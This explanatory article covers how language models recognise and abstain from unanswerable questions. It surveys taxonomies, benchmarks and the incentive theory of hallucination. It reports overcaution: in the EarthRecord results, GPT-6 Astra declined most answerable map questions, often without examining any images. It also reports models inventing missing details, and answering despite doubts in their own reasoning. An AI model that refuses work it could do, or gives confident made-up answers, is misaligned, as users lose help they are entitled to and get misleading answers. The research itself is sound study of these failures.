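# Teaching language models to recognize questions they cannot answer

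## What makes a question unanswerable for a language model?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Models usually answer the questions people ask, but some questions require information they don't have access to, however much they have learned, such as the current temperature outside or news from after their training ended. The sensible response then is abstention, which means withholding a definite answer by saying "I don't know", expressing doubt or naming what is missing. Researchers use the word "unanswerable" for several different things, which causes much confusion.

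### How a model comes by its knowledge

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that make it up. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the training text for that model, released in September 2026, came to more than 10 trillion tokens and included web pages that the company's crawler gathered between about March 2013 and May 2026.

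Language models store facts in their parameters, which have limited capacity. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, draws on earlier measurements to put this capacity at roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter. A model cannot use reasoning to derive a fact such as the year an institution was founded, so it has to store it. Even if the model can narrow the year to the last five centuries, it needs about 9 more bits to store the exact year. So models keep common facts and lose rare ones, and bigger models keep more of the rare ones.

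*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes the further stages of training in their usual order. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good responses to instructions. Preference training uses people's comparisons between responses to push the model toward the ones they liked better. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model is rewarded when an automatic check finds its answer correct. These later stages mostly shape what a model does with the knowledge it has, including whether it ever declines to answer.

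A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Training data can extend past the stated cutoff. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a page of developer documentation, states a cutoff of 30 April 2026, but the training summary mentions some data from as late as August. Anthropic publishes two dates for its models. Its *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of February 2025, the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* states that the same model's training data ran to July 2025, so its knowledge of the months in between is presumably patchy.

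A model's knowledge can end before its stated cutoff. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), a study of models for financial backtesting, found that Llama-3.3-70B's knowledge ended ten quarters early. Anthropic lists June 2026 as the cutoff for its newest Claude models, so in December 2026 one of them without tools would lack about six months of information.

Tools change which questions a model can answer. A model with a search engine, a calculator or a database connection can request information while it answers, and the result is added to its context without changing its parameters.

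### Four things that people call unanswerable

*HonestLLM* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) mentions two questions that illustrate the main distinction. A model may fail both to name the mayor of Chicago in 1895 and to help verify the tickets for tomorrow's trip to Chicago, but for quite different reasons.

The mayor's name has been on record for more than a century. Whether a model can give it depends on its training data and how much of that data it retained. Li tracked how several generations of models handled similar facts, the challenge titles of Hackergame, a yearly hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o could confirm that the contest existed but made up the titles. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real titles from the 2023 contest, and by April 2026 several models could list challenges from several years. The 2023 titles had not changed between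 these tests. Facts like these are unlearned, and the remedy is more data or a larger model.

A question is unanswerable for a language model when the model's position (its training data, its tools, the evidence in front of it and the date) rules out a reliable answer, however capable the model is. Suppose a user asks whether their flight is still scheduled as of this afternoon. The booking is in an airline's database, and no amount of web text would give the model its current status. Now suppose the airline has cancelled the flight in one case but not in another, while the model has the same training data, prompt, tool results and date in both. The model must respond the same way in both cases, apart from randomness in how it picks words, so any definite answer is wrong in one of them.

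Reliability is a matter of degree. If p is the position and a is a possible answer, the best chance any model has of being right is the largest value of P(a | p), the probability of the most likely answer given everything in p. A more capable model can reach this limit but not exceed it. Whether the limit is high enough depends on what the user wants the answer for.

A model may be unable to answer a question even when the fact it asks about is not recent. *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026) describes a system that fills in forms using documents a student uploads. One form asks whether the applicant has ever had a felony conviction. The applicant knows the answer, which may have been settled for years, but the system can't determine it unless someone uploads a legal record. In automated tests, the system flagged 15 to 20% of questions as unanswerable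 because it lacked information. It is designed to return such questions to the student.

A known unknown is a question that nobody has an established answer to yet. Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge of Knowledge*, collected 3,437 such questions from crowd workers, using the term broadly enough to include ambiguous questions and questions with false assumptions. One example is whether there is other intelligent life in the universe. Some known unknowns are resolved by new discoveries, and models now make some of these. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model with helping to solve long-standing problems in mathematics. Questions about the future are a borderline case, since nobody knows the answer yet but people may know it once the date has passed.

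Other questions are unanswerable because the question itself is defective. Gao and colleagues give the example "How do I charge my phone using photosynthesis?", which rests on a false premise. Kirichenko and colleagues give an underspecified question, in which the owner of a dog prescribed 5 mg/kg of prednisone asks for the dose without giving the dog's weight. Adding the weight would make the question answerable. The dataset in *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) includes 800 defective mathematics questions, such as solving x² = −4 over the real numbers, and deliberately leaves out questions about future values and unknown quantities in the real world.

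Unanswerable questions can be sorted by what would have to change before a good answer became possible. The model would need different training to answer the question about the mayor, and access to outside information to answer the one about the tickets. Human knowledge would have to advance to settle whether there is life elsewhere, and the question about the dog would itself have to change. A useful abstention identifies what is missing, whereas a bare "I don't know" gives the dog's owner nothing to act on. The line between what a model hasn't learned and what it can't access is somewhat blurry. A model whose training data had no record of the mayor is as cut off from him as from the tickets, although its developer could have included that record but not information about tomorrow's flight.

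Existing taxonomies tend not to separate questions that further training would help a model answer from those it would not. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, calls a piece of knowledge "model-specific unknown" if question-and-answer pairs expressing it exist but the model gives every correct answer a probability below some small threshold. It calls the knowledge "model-agnostic unknown" if no such pairs exist because no human has the answer. The question about the tickets is model-specific under this definition, because somebody at the airline can see the booking. The question about the mayor is too, since the survey puts outdated knowledge in the same category. Yet further training would teach the model who the mayor is and would not help it answer the question about the tickets.

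### One question from four positions

Take the question "What is the temperature in Oslo right now?"

A language model with no tools and no date in its prompt cannot give the current temperature in Oslo. It has only the information about Oslo's climate from its training data, and it cannot determine whether the current month is January or July. It can give the usual temperature range over a year, and it should add that it has no current reading.

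If the model has a clock, it can narrow the range to temperatures that are normal for, say, an early afternoon in December. That range would help someone packing a suitcase, but it isn't the actual temperature.

A model with search can, for most purposes, answer a question about the current temperature by finding a weather service's reading, provided it takes account of the time on the page. This morning's reading is recent enough for choosing a coat, but perhaps not for judging whether the road has iced over. How recent the evidence must be depends on how quickly the answer changes. In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) labeled 4,031 questions by how often each answer changes and whether that rate is steady or depends on circumstances.

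With a live sensor feed, only ordinary doubts remain, such as where the sensor is and whether it works. If the feed drops out, the model can again use only its clock and the December average.

The question and the model's parameters are the same in all four versions, so a claim that the question is "unanswerable in principle" must specify what the model has access to. It must also specify how precise the answer has to be, because even a bare model can safely say that Oslo is below 60 °C.

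Gao and colleagues deliberately set this variation aside in a footnote, which restricts their work to the model by itself and excludes agents, meaning models that work with external databases and tools. Within that limit, the labels in HoneSet, their dataset of 930 queries beyond a language model's abilities, make sense. Some are now out of date. One sample query asks the model to read the emotions of people in a photo, which a text-only model could not do, but GPT-6 Astra takes images as input.

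Their example of computing e¹⁰ has dated for a different reason. They wanted a model to admit a high risk of error and suggest a calculator, which was fair advice for the models of 2024. But the number (about 22,026.47) follows from the definition of e, so the only obstacle was a model's skill at arithmetic, not its position. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. Limits of skill go away as models improve, but without tools GPT-6 Astra could no more answer the question about the tickets than Llama 2 could.

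### How researchers have divided the field

Three widely used collections each have six categories, but the categories differ. The table lines them up by what is missing, an arrangement that none of the three papers uses. The numbers after the Known-Unknown Questions categories are question counts.

| What is missing | HoneSet | Known-Unknown Questions | AbstentionBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current or external information | Latest information with external services | – | Stale |
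| An event that has yet to happen | – | Future unknown (659) | – |
| An established answer | – | Unsolved problem (437); counterfactual (568) | Answer unknown |
| A true premise | User input not enough or with wrong information | False assumption (520) | False premise |
| A necessary detail | User input not enough or with wrong information | Ambiguous (577) | Underspecified context; underspecified intent |
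| An answer independent of viewpoint | – | Controversial (676) | Subjective |
| Expertise | Professional capability in specific domains | – | – |
| Senses, a body or a data format | Interactivity sensory processing; modality mismatch | – | – |
| A human self | Self identity cognition | – | – |

These categories are rough. Kirichenko and colleagues warn that their scenarios are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and "answer unknown" includes some questions about the future. HoneSet's professional category is the loosest, including both a request to solve the Goldbach conjecture, an open problem when the dataset appeared, and specialist jobs such as mapping methylation across a genome. None of the sample queries that the paper lists by field depends on the chance to examine a case and the authority to act on it, which a doctor or lawyer has and a model lacks.

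Only a few rows concern what information the model has access to, so an overall score may not show whether a model recognizes when it lacks that information. Known-Unknown Questions has no category for live information, so a model could do well on the whole collection and still invent an answer when asked for the current temperature in Oslo. AbstentionBench comes closer to testing this, because it treats a question from FreshQA, one of its sources, as unanswerable if the right answer has changed since the most recent model's cutoff. The label therefore depends on a date as well as on the wording.

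*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao et al., 2024), a survey of abstention research, proposes a more general framework with three perspectives, each scored from 0 to 1. The function a(x) measures the degree to which the query x has an answer, c(x, y) measures the model's confidence in its response y, and h measures how well the query and response accord with human values, which brings in refusals on grounds of safety or privacy. The system abstains fully if any score is 0 and answers fully if all are 1. Otherwise it abstains partially, according to a rule M that combines the scores and that the designer chooses to suit the application.

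The framework is useful for separating dangerous questions from unanswerable ones. It handles access to information less well, because a(x) depends only on the query and has the same value for a question about Oslo's temperature whether or not the model has a sensor feed. The framework then has to rely on the confidence term, which works only if the model's confidence drops when it lacks the information. The problem shows in the survey's own examples, which place a question about the fastest transport in 2050 under the query but datasets about events after a model's cutoff under the model's knowledge. Replacing a(x) with a(x, p), where p is the model's position, would put both in the same category.

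### Counting abstentions

Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention broadly, as any response that refrains from directly answering, including responses that answer one part of a question and flag the rest. They used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to decide which responses qualify, and it classified 88% of a hand-labeled sample correctly.

With that done, two ratios describe a model's behavior. Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstains, and abstention precision is the share of its abstentions that were right. The results in *Jev in Medicine* (2026) illustrate how far apart the two can lie. A model named Jev took 1,373 multiple-choice medical questions, and for 162 of them the right choice was "I don't know or cannot answer". (These were largely defective questions: 100 concerned an organ that does not exist.)

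| | Jev abstained | Jev chose another option | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions | 17 | 145 | 162 |
| Answerable questions | 1 | 1,210 | 1,211 |
| Total | 18 | 1,355 | 1,373 |

Jev abstained on 18 of the 1,373 questions and was right to do so on 17 of them, a precision of 94.4%. It should have abstained on 162, so its recall was 17/162, or 10.5%. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), stays close to the lower of the two figures and here is 18.9%. F1 is a poor guide by itself, because a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have perfect recall, a precision of 11.8% and an F1 of 21.1%, slightly better than Jev's.

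Papers also disagree about what recall means. Wen and colleagues include answerable questions that the model got wrong in the denominator, because they think it should have abstained on those too. Jev got 200 answerable questions wrong, and counting them cuts its recall to 17/362, or 4.7%. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, argues for separating wrong answers to answerable questions from answers to questions that the model should not have attempted. For questions out of a model's reach, the AbstentionBench version of recall is the cleaner measure, because a model cannot raise it just by learning more medicine.

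## How well do current models recognize such questions?

In the largest test of abstention, from 2025, the best model abstained on 71% of the questions where it should have, and two models trained to reason step by step did much worse. Some models from 2026 are good at noticing missing evidence, but several of them also decline questions they could have answered. All these scores are hard to interpret because a model can often spot an unanswerable question from its wording alone.

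### From SQuAD 2.0 to SelfAware

Early tests measured reading comprehension. SQuAD 2.0, from 2018, pairs each question with a passage, and for some questions the passage doesn't contain the answer. Those questions were written adversarially, as Amayuelas and colleagues point out, so a careless reader will tend to answer them anyway. A model that does well can recognize when a passage lacks the answer, but another text might contain it.

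Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, looked for questions that no additional text could answer. BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, had only 23, so the researchers gathered 2,858 candidates from websites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks. Three analysts, who could use search engines, independently judged each candidate, and the researchers kept the 1,032 that all three considered unanswerable.

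The SelfAware dataset combines unanswerable questions with 2,337 answerable ones for comparison, taken from three older datasets (1,487 from SQuAD, 668 from TriviaQA and 182 from HotpotQA). The researchers used SimCSE, a program that measures how close two sentences are in meaning, to select the answerable questions nearest to the unanswerable ones. When they sorted 100 of the unanswerable questions by hand, 27 were matters of taste, 25 lacked a scientific consensus, 23 were philosophical, 15 concerned imagined futures and 10 were mathematics problems with too many variables. None of these categories covers live information or private records.

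A program scored the responses by comparing them with a list of uncertain sentences. On a sample of 100 questions, GPT-4 reached an F1 of 75.5%, and two human volunteers who had half an hour each averaged 84.9%. By the arithmetic of the previous section, a program that always abstained would get 46.9% on the full set. Some models scored lower, including the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 before any chat training, for which Amayuelas and colleagues measured 36.2%.

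GPT-4 got only 42.6% of the "answerable" questions right, although Yin and colleagues assumed that a model would know the answers because they are on Wikipedia. For many of the rest, "I don't know" would have been the honest reply, but the scoring counts it as a mistake.

### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench to cover many kinds of unanswerable question. They reviewed 82 existing datasets in depth, kept those where abstention was sometimes the right response, and added three that they had altered themselves. The benchmark has 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, and more than 35,000 questions. They left out SelfAware because its questions aren't labeled by type.

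Many of the unanswerable questions are ordinary questions with information removed. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the researchers kept the final question and removed everything before it. For MediQ, a set of medical questions, they removed all the information about the patient. The test also includes the intact versions as answerable questions.

Recall was nearly perfect on BIG-Bench's known unknowns and nearly zero on MediQ, where models chose a diagnosis or treatment for a patient they had no information about. The MediQ result matters more for this subject. A model has probably read many texts that call the existence of life elsewhere an open question, but it can't learn about a particular patient from its training.

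The table gives averages over all the datasets for ten of the 20 models.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77% | 67% |
| o1 | 80% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B (Qwen2.5 32B with reasoning training) | 80% | 43% |
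| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B (Llama 3.3 70B with reasoning training) | 81% | 46% |

Model size made almost no difference. The largest Llama 3.1 has about fifty times as many parameters as the smallest, but its recall was only two points higher. Yin and colleagues had found that F1 rose steadily as models grew. But their smallest models were very weak (one answered only 2.5% of the answerable questions correctly), so size may stop helping before 8 billion parameters. Precision was close to 100% on most datasets, so these models rarely abstained when they shouldn't have.

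Reasoning training made the models worse at recognizing unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues report an average drop in recall of 24%, but the table shows that this figure is in percentage points. Llama 3.3 lost 20 points and Qwen2.5 lost 28, which were 30% and 39% of their recall. Recall also fell in mathematics and science, where reasoning training improves accuracy. The models often invented the missing part of a problem and then solved it. Their written reasoning expressed doubt more often than their final answers did, so in some cases a model raised the right objection and then answered anyway.

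To find out which stage of training is responsible, the researchers used Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a copy from every stage.

| Stage | Recall, 8B model | Recall, 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only (Llama 3.1) | 44% | 49% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 57% |
| After preference training | 53% | 67% |
| After RLVR | 51% | 66% |

Preference training helped the most. RLVR reduced recall, and Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding clear-cut correct answers harms a model's handling of uncertain questions. But the loss is only one or two points, compared with 20 and 28 for the two models with the large drops. Those models also learned to reason by imitating reasoning that other models had written, without RLVR of their own. So the experiment gives some support to the idea that RLVR discourages abstention, but it doesn't explain the large drops.

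Unlike recall on the other question types, recall on underspecified questions fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning, possibly because the training examples include few questions with missing details.

Longer reasoning didn't help either. The researchers cut off s1.1's reasoning at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens and forced it to answer. Its accuracy rose with more tokens, but its recall stayed flat on the altered GSM8K problems and fell on another set of defective mathematics problems. OpenAI's o1 showed no clear pattern. On graduate-level science questions, its recall was 63% at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high.

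A system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's question) worked better. When it described the situations that call for abstention, recall rose for both ordinary and reasoning models, with little loss of precision. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this fixes an underlying inability to reason about uncertainty. But a model that abstains when told which situations call for it must have some way of recognizing them, so part of the failure may be a habit of answering.

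### Models of 2026

All those models date from 2024 and early 2025. Researchers who train models to abstain still use AbstentionBench, but their scores are hard to compare with the original ones. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), for instance, uses a sample of 8,220 prompts and identifies its own model's abstentions by matching an exact phrase, without a judge.

For the leading models, there are regular results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall that a benchmarking company released in October 2026. A correct answer raises the score, a wrong one lowers it, and declining costs nothing. Scores run from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the responses that weren't correct:

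hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, at 68%. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to about 22% of the questions, or roughly two thirds of those it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%, which together with its score implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and declined most of the rest. It ranks first, despite giving fewer correct answers than Fable 5.1, because it declines to answer more often.

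Scores have risen quickly. When the test began, in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that frontier models scored only slightly above 0. In a later set of results from Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33 and GPT-5.5 scored 20. GPT-5.5 got 57% right, so by the same arithmetic it gave a wrong answer instead of declining on about 86% of the remaining questions. The newest version of the test is harder for most models because the company removed questions that had become too easy, but the top score has still risen to 54.

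However, every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer. A model that declines to answer one has recognized that it never learned a fact, which is a different skill from recognizing that its position makes a question impossible for it to answer.

*EarthRecord* (2026) comes closer to that second skill. It gives AI agents tools for examining four decades of satellite images and asks them about changes in the land. The agents can answer any question by saying that the evidence is insufficient, which is correct for 12 of the questions. Each model attempted every question three times, so it had 36 chances to abstain correctly. Ten models did so at least 30 times, while Kimi K2.5 did so 20 times and Gemini 3 Flash only 5. Twelve questions is a small sample, but most of these models clearly can abstain when the evidence is insufficient.

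Some models also abstained when the evidence was available. The next table covers 41 answerable questions that require a map, with three attempts at each. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 1 | 72 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61 | 5 | 57 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 35 | 6 | 82 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 88 | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85 | 27 | 11 |

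GPT-6 Astra almost never gave a wrong answer, but it declined to answer in more than half of these attempts. Across a broader group of 73 recognition questions, including these 41, it declined 25 on all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time. Astra and the two GPT-6.1 models typically abstained after only two or three tool calls, mostly without looking at a single image. When they did answer, they typically made five to ten calls. AbstentionBench found very little over-refusal in the models of 2024, so the problem has partly reversed, at least in this setting.

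### Clues in the wording

In *Know2Guess*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test of 1,200 questions and then checked whether their 240 unanswerable questions were too easy to spot. Some of these ask about invented people and places, such as the artist behind a mural in the civic hall of "Alderport". Others link plausible things in a way that no source supports, and the rest leave out a necessary detail.

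The check used a very simple classifier with no knowledge of the world, which looks only at words, word pairs and short strings of letters. Given one unanswerable and one answerable question at random, it ranked the unanswerable one as more suspicious about 98% of the time. At its default threshold, it caught only 46% of the unanswerable questions but raised no false alarms. Words like "observatory", "composer" and "festival" distinguished the two kinds of question. A language model could use the same clues, so a high score on these questions doesn't show that the model has compared them with what it knows.

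The study tested nine open-weight models. Qwen3-8B abstained on every unanswerable question, but also on 36% of the answerable ones. Qwen3.5-9B had the best balance, abstaining on 92% of the unanswerable questions and 6% of the answerable ones. Llama-3-8B's result depended heavily on the prompt. It abstained on 11% of the unanswerable questions with the standard instructions and on 73% with a more compact version, while its accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 41% to 37%.

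SelfAware is open to a similar objection. According to *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025), sorting its questions mainly requires reading comprehension. For example, one asks whether you would rather be shot into space or explore the deepest part of the sea. A model can classify this as a matter of taste without using its own knowledge.

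A further doubt, mentioned in *EARS* (2026), is that artificially altered questions may not resemble the requests that real users make. A mathematics problem is visibly incomplete without its first three sentences, but a model can't tell from the wording of "Is my flight still on time?" whether it can answer.

A good test would keep the question fixed and change something else, such as the answer options or the available information. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) does this with multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. In one condition, the correct answer is among the options. In the other, the researchers change only that option, replacing it with another wrong answer, so that abstaining becomes the only correct choice. They put 194 questions to eight models in both conditions, three times each. The questions remain answerable in principle, so the test measures whether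 a model notices that none of the options is right. The same design would suit questions about live information. For example, researchers could ask a model for the temperature in Oslo with and without a sensor feed and compare its responses.

### Judges and leaked questions

AbstentionBench uses a language model as a judge to decide which responses are abstentions. To measure the judge's accuracy, Kirichenko and colleagues labeled 300 responses by hand, using half to refine the judge and half to test it, and found that it was 88% accurate. (*TIAR* (2026), a paper on training models to abstain, gives the accuracy as 82.3%.) The published precision and recall imply that the judge missed about 17% of real abstentions and mistook about 9% of direct answers for abstentions. If those rates held everywhere, even a perfect model would score only about 83%. Models scored close to 100% on BIG-Bench's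 known unknowns, so the judge's errors must be concentrated in other datasets. This makes comparisons between datasets less reliable than comparisons between models on the same dataset.

The judge's instructions also include the correct label for each question, with a warning that the label may be unreliable. A judge that sees the label "should abstain" may count a vague response as an abstention, which would inflate every model's score. Gaps of two or three points between models probably don't mean much, but judge error can't easily explain a drop of 20 or more.

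Contamination is another worry, because public test questions can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then repeat a memorized response. Tülu 3's training data, for example, includes part of CoCoNot, one of the AbstentionBench sources. Meng and colleagues tried to measure the effect by comparing answerable questions with a high and a low risk of exposure. After they matched the two groups by zone, subject and question type, only ten questions remained in each. The difference between the groups ranged from 10 points in one direction to 10 in the other, depending on the model, so the comparison is inconclusive.

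AA-Omniscience offers better evidence because it keeps some of its questions private, so most companies can't train on them. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average, so leaks of the public questions into training data don't seem to have inflated its results.

### Labels that expire

A question that was unanswerable when someone labeled it may later become answerable. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians had verified it with several proof checkers by the next day. Two months earlier, an OpenAI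 model had resolved the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations for fluid flow. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* counts it as only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved.

If one of the "unsolved problem" items in Known-Unknown Questions asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, its label is now wrong. The examples in the dataset's paper and in Yin and colleagues' paper are still labeled correctly, since nobody yet has a physical theory of everything or knows whether we are alone in the universe.

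Even for a solved problem, the right response depends on what the model knows and can find out, so no single fixed label is right for every model. The Riemann hypothesis is no longer a known unknown, but a model without tools whose training ended in June 2026 has no record of the proof. Unless it can find a proof itself, it should reply that the problem was open as of its cutoff. A model with search should answer yes.

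Less famous unsolved problems get solved too. *UQ* (2025) collects unsolved questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. According to the paper, some of them may be unsolved only because they have received little attention. Stanford's *About Unsolved Questions* lists 500 questions, of which models have solved 10.

Some of AbstentionBench's labels are out of date too. Its unanswerable FreshQA questions are those whose answers changed between 28 October and 18 December 2024, too late for the models in the study to have learned the new answers. A model trained in 2026 may well have learned them, but the benchmark would count giving them as a failure to abstain. Rerunning it on new models without revising these labels would make those models look worse than they are. Some of its questions about things a text-only assistant can't do are also out of date, like HoneSet's.

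Taking questions from after a model's training cutoff doesn't guarantee that the model can't answer them. *DeclineCraft* (2026) draws its unanswerable questions from web pages that appeared after the models' training data ended. GPT-OSS 120B still scored 19.8% accuracy on these questions without search, even though its published cutoff is earlier than all of those pages. It may have guessed some answers correctly, and some of the facts may have been public before the pages appeared.

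## Why do models answer questions they cannot answer?

One explanation is that models guess because guessing earns better test scores. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. It defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, such as an invented date of birth. It argues that pretraining causes these errors and that they survive later training because most tests give no credit for "I don't know".

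### Guessing under the usual scoring

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability q of being right therefore earns q points on average, so any guess with a nonzero chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. A blind guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 times, so 1,000 guesses earn about 2.7 points and produce about 997 false dates. On 1,000 questions with four options each, blind guessing earns 250 points on average.

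Kalai and colleagues prove that when a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for an error or an abstention, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever a model believes about the answer. The proof assumes that some response other than an abstention would earn the point. There are finitely many possible responses, so at least one has a nonzero chance of being right and therefore a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its grading guide "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

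*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version of the paper published in Nature, tested a simple way to reduce guessing on four models, using the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA test. With the fix, a model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent.

| Model | Correct, per 100 questions | Correct, with the fix | Correct minus wrong | Correct minus wrong, with the fix |
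|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 43 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 5 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 7 | 14 |

A developer who judged models by accuracy would reject the fix for all four, while one who subtracted a point for each error would adopt it for all four. The experiment doesn't show that developers choose this way. Kalai and colleagues state that test scores influence the choice of data, architectures and algorithms throughout development. This is plausible, but they don't measure the influence.

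### Errors that begin in pretraining

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time. Their theory explains why a model that has only been pretrained would do this even if its training text contained no errors.

They compare writing a response with an easier task, which is judging whether a given response is valid. Half the test cases for this task are valid responses from the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do the task if it counts a response as valid whenever it gives that response a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The main bound is:

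err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, err_iiv is the share of cases it misjudges in the "is it valid?" task, and |V| is the number of valid responses. δ compares the total probability the model gives to responses above the threshold with their total probability in the training text. If wrong responses far outnumber valid ones and δ is small, a model writes errors at least about twice as often as it misjudges validity.

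Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to judge it. Birthdays don't, and a model has no way to tell a valid date from the 364 others for someone it has never read about. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a second bound based on s, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. A high s suggests that many more facts never appeared at all. For birthdays, with N training examples, the bound is:

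err ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If s, the share of examples that are one-offs, is 20% and N is a billion, the two middle terms are about half a percentage point each, so a model with a small δ gets at least about 19% wrong. Country capitals appear many times in any large body of text, so s is close to zero and the bound does not predict errors on them.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text isn't enough to stop a model from answering questions it cannot answer. Pretraining teaches the model how often people answer a given kind of question, which has little to do with whether the model has learned the answer.

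A model that may abstain can avoid errors without violating the bound, because the bound depends on δ. Suppose the training text always gives a date and a model always replies "I don't know". The model puts all its probability on a response that the text never contains, so δ is 1 and the right-hand side of the main bound falls below zero. Pretraining pushes δ toward zero, because a model with a large δ could fit its training text better, but later training doesn't have to keep it there. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that answers from a fixed database and a calculator, says "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinates. So their theory explains where the errors come from, but a developer can still remove them through later training.

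### The hallucination tax

The clearest evidence that rewards affect abstention comes from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025). They trained four small models with RLVR on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, each with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. But every problem in the standard training set had an answer, so that reply never earned a reward.

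After training, the models abstained much less on unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate fell from 30% to 8% on a sample from UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems. The other models had rarely abstained even before training, and their rates also fell sharply. In Tülu 3, RLVR lowered abstention by only a point or two, so the size of the drop evidently depends on the model and the training mix.

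Shi and colleagues next replaced some of the training problems with unanswerable versions. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these, for example by deleting a key condition, making one vague or adding a contradiction. A model now earned 1 for solving an answerable problem or abstaining on an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the results when the altered problems made up 10% of the training data. The accuracy figures are for 40 problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, averaged over eight runs.

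| Model | Abstention on UMWP, standard RLVR | Abstention on UMWP, 10% unanswerable | Accuracy, standard RLVR | Accuracy, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 55% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 57% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 15% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 57% | 47% |

For the three larger models, a modest change in the data had a very large effect. Accuracy fell less on most of the other mathematics tests, usually by five points or less. But when half the training problems were unanswerable, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B fell from about 55% to 45%. Faulty labels may explain some of the loss, since in a hand-checked sample only about 87% of the problems o3-mini altered were unanswerable. On the rest, the training rewarded a model for not answering a problem it might have solved.

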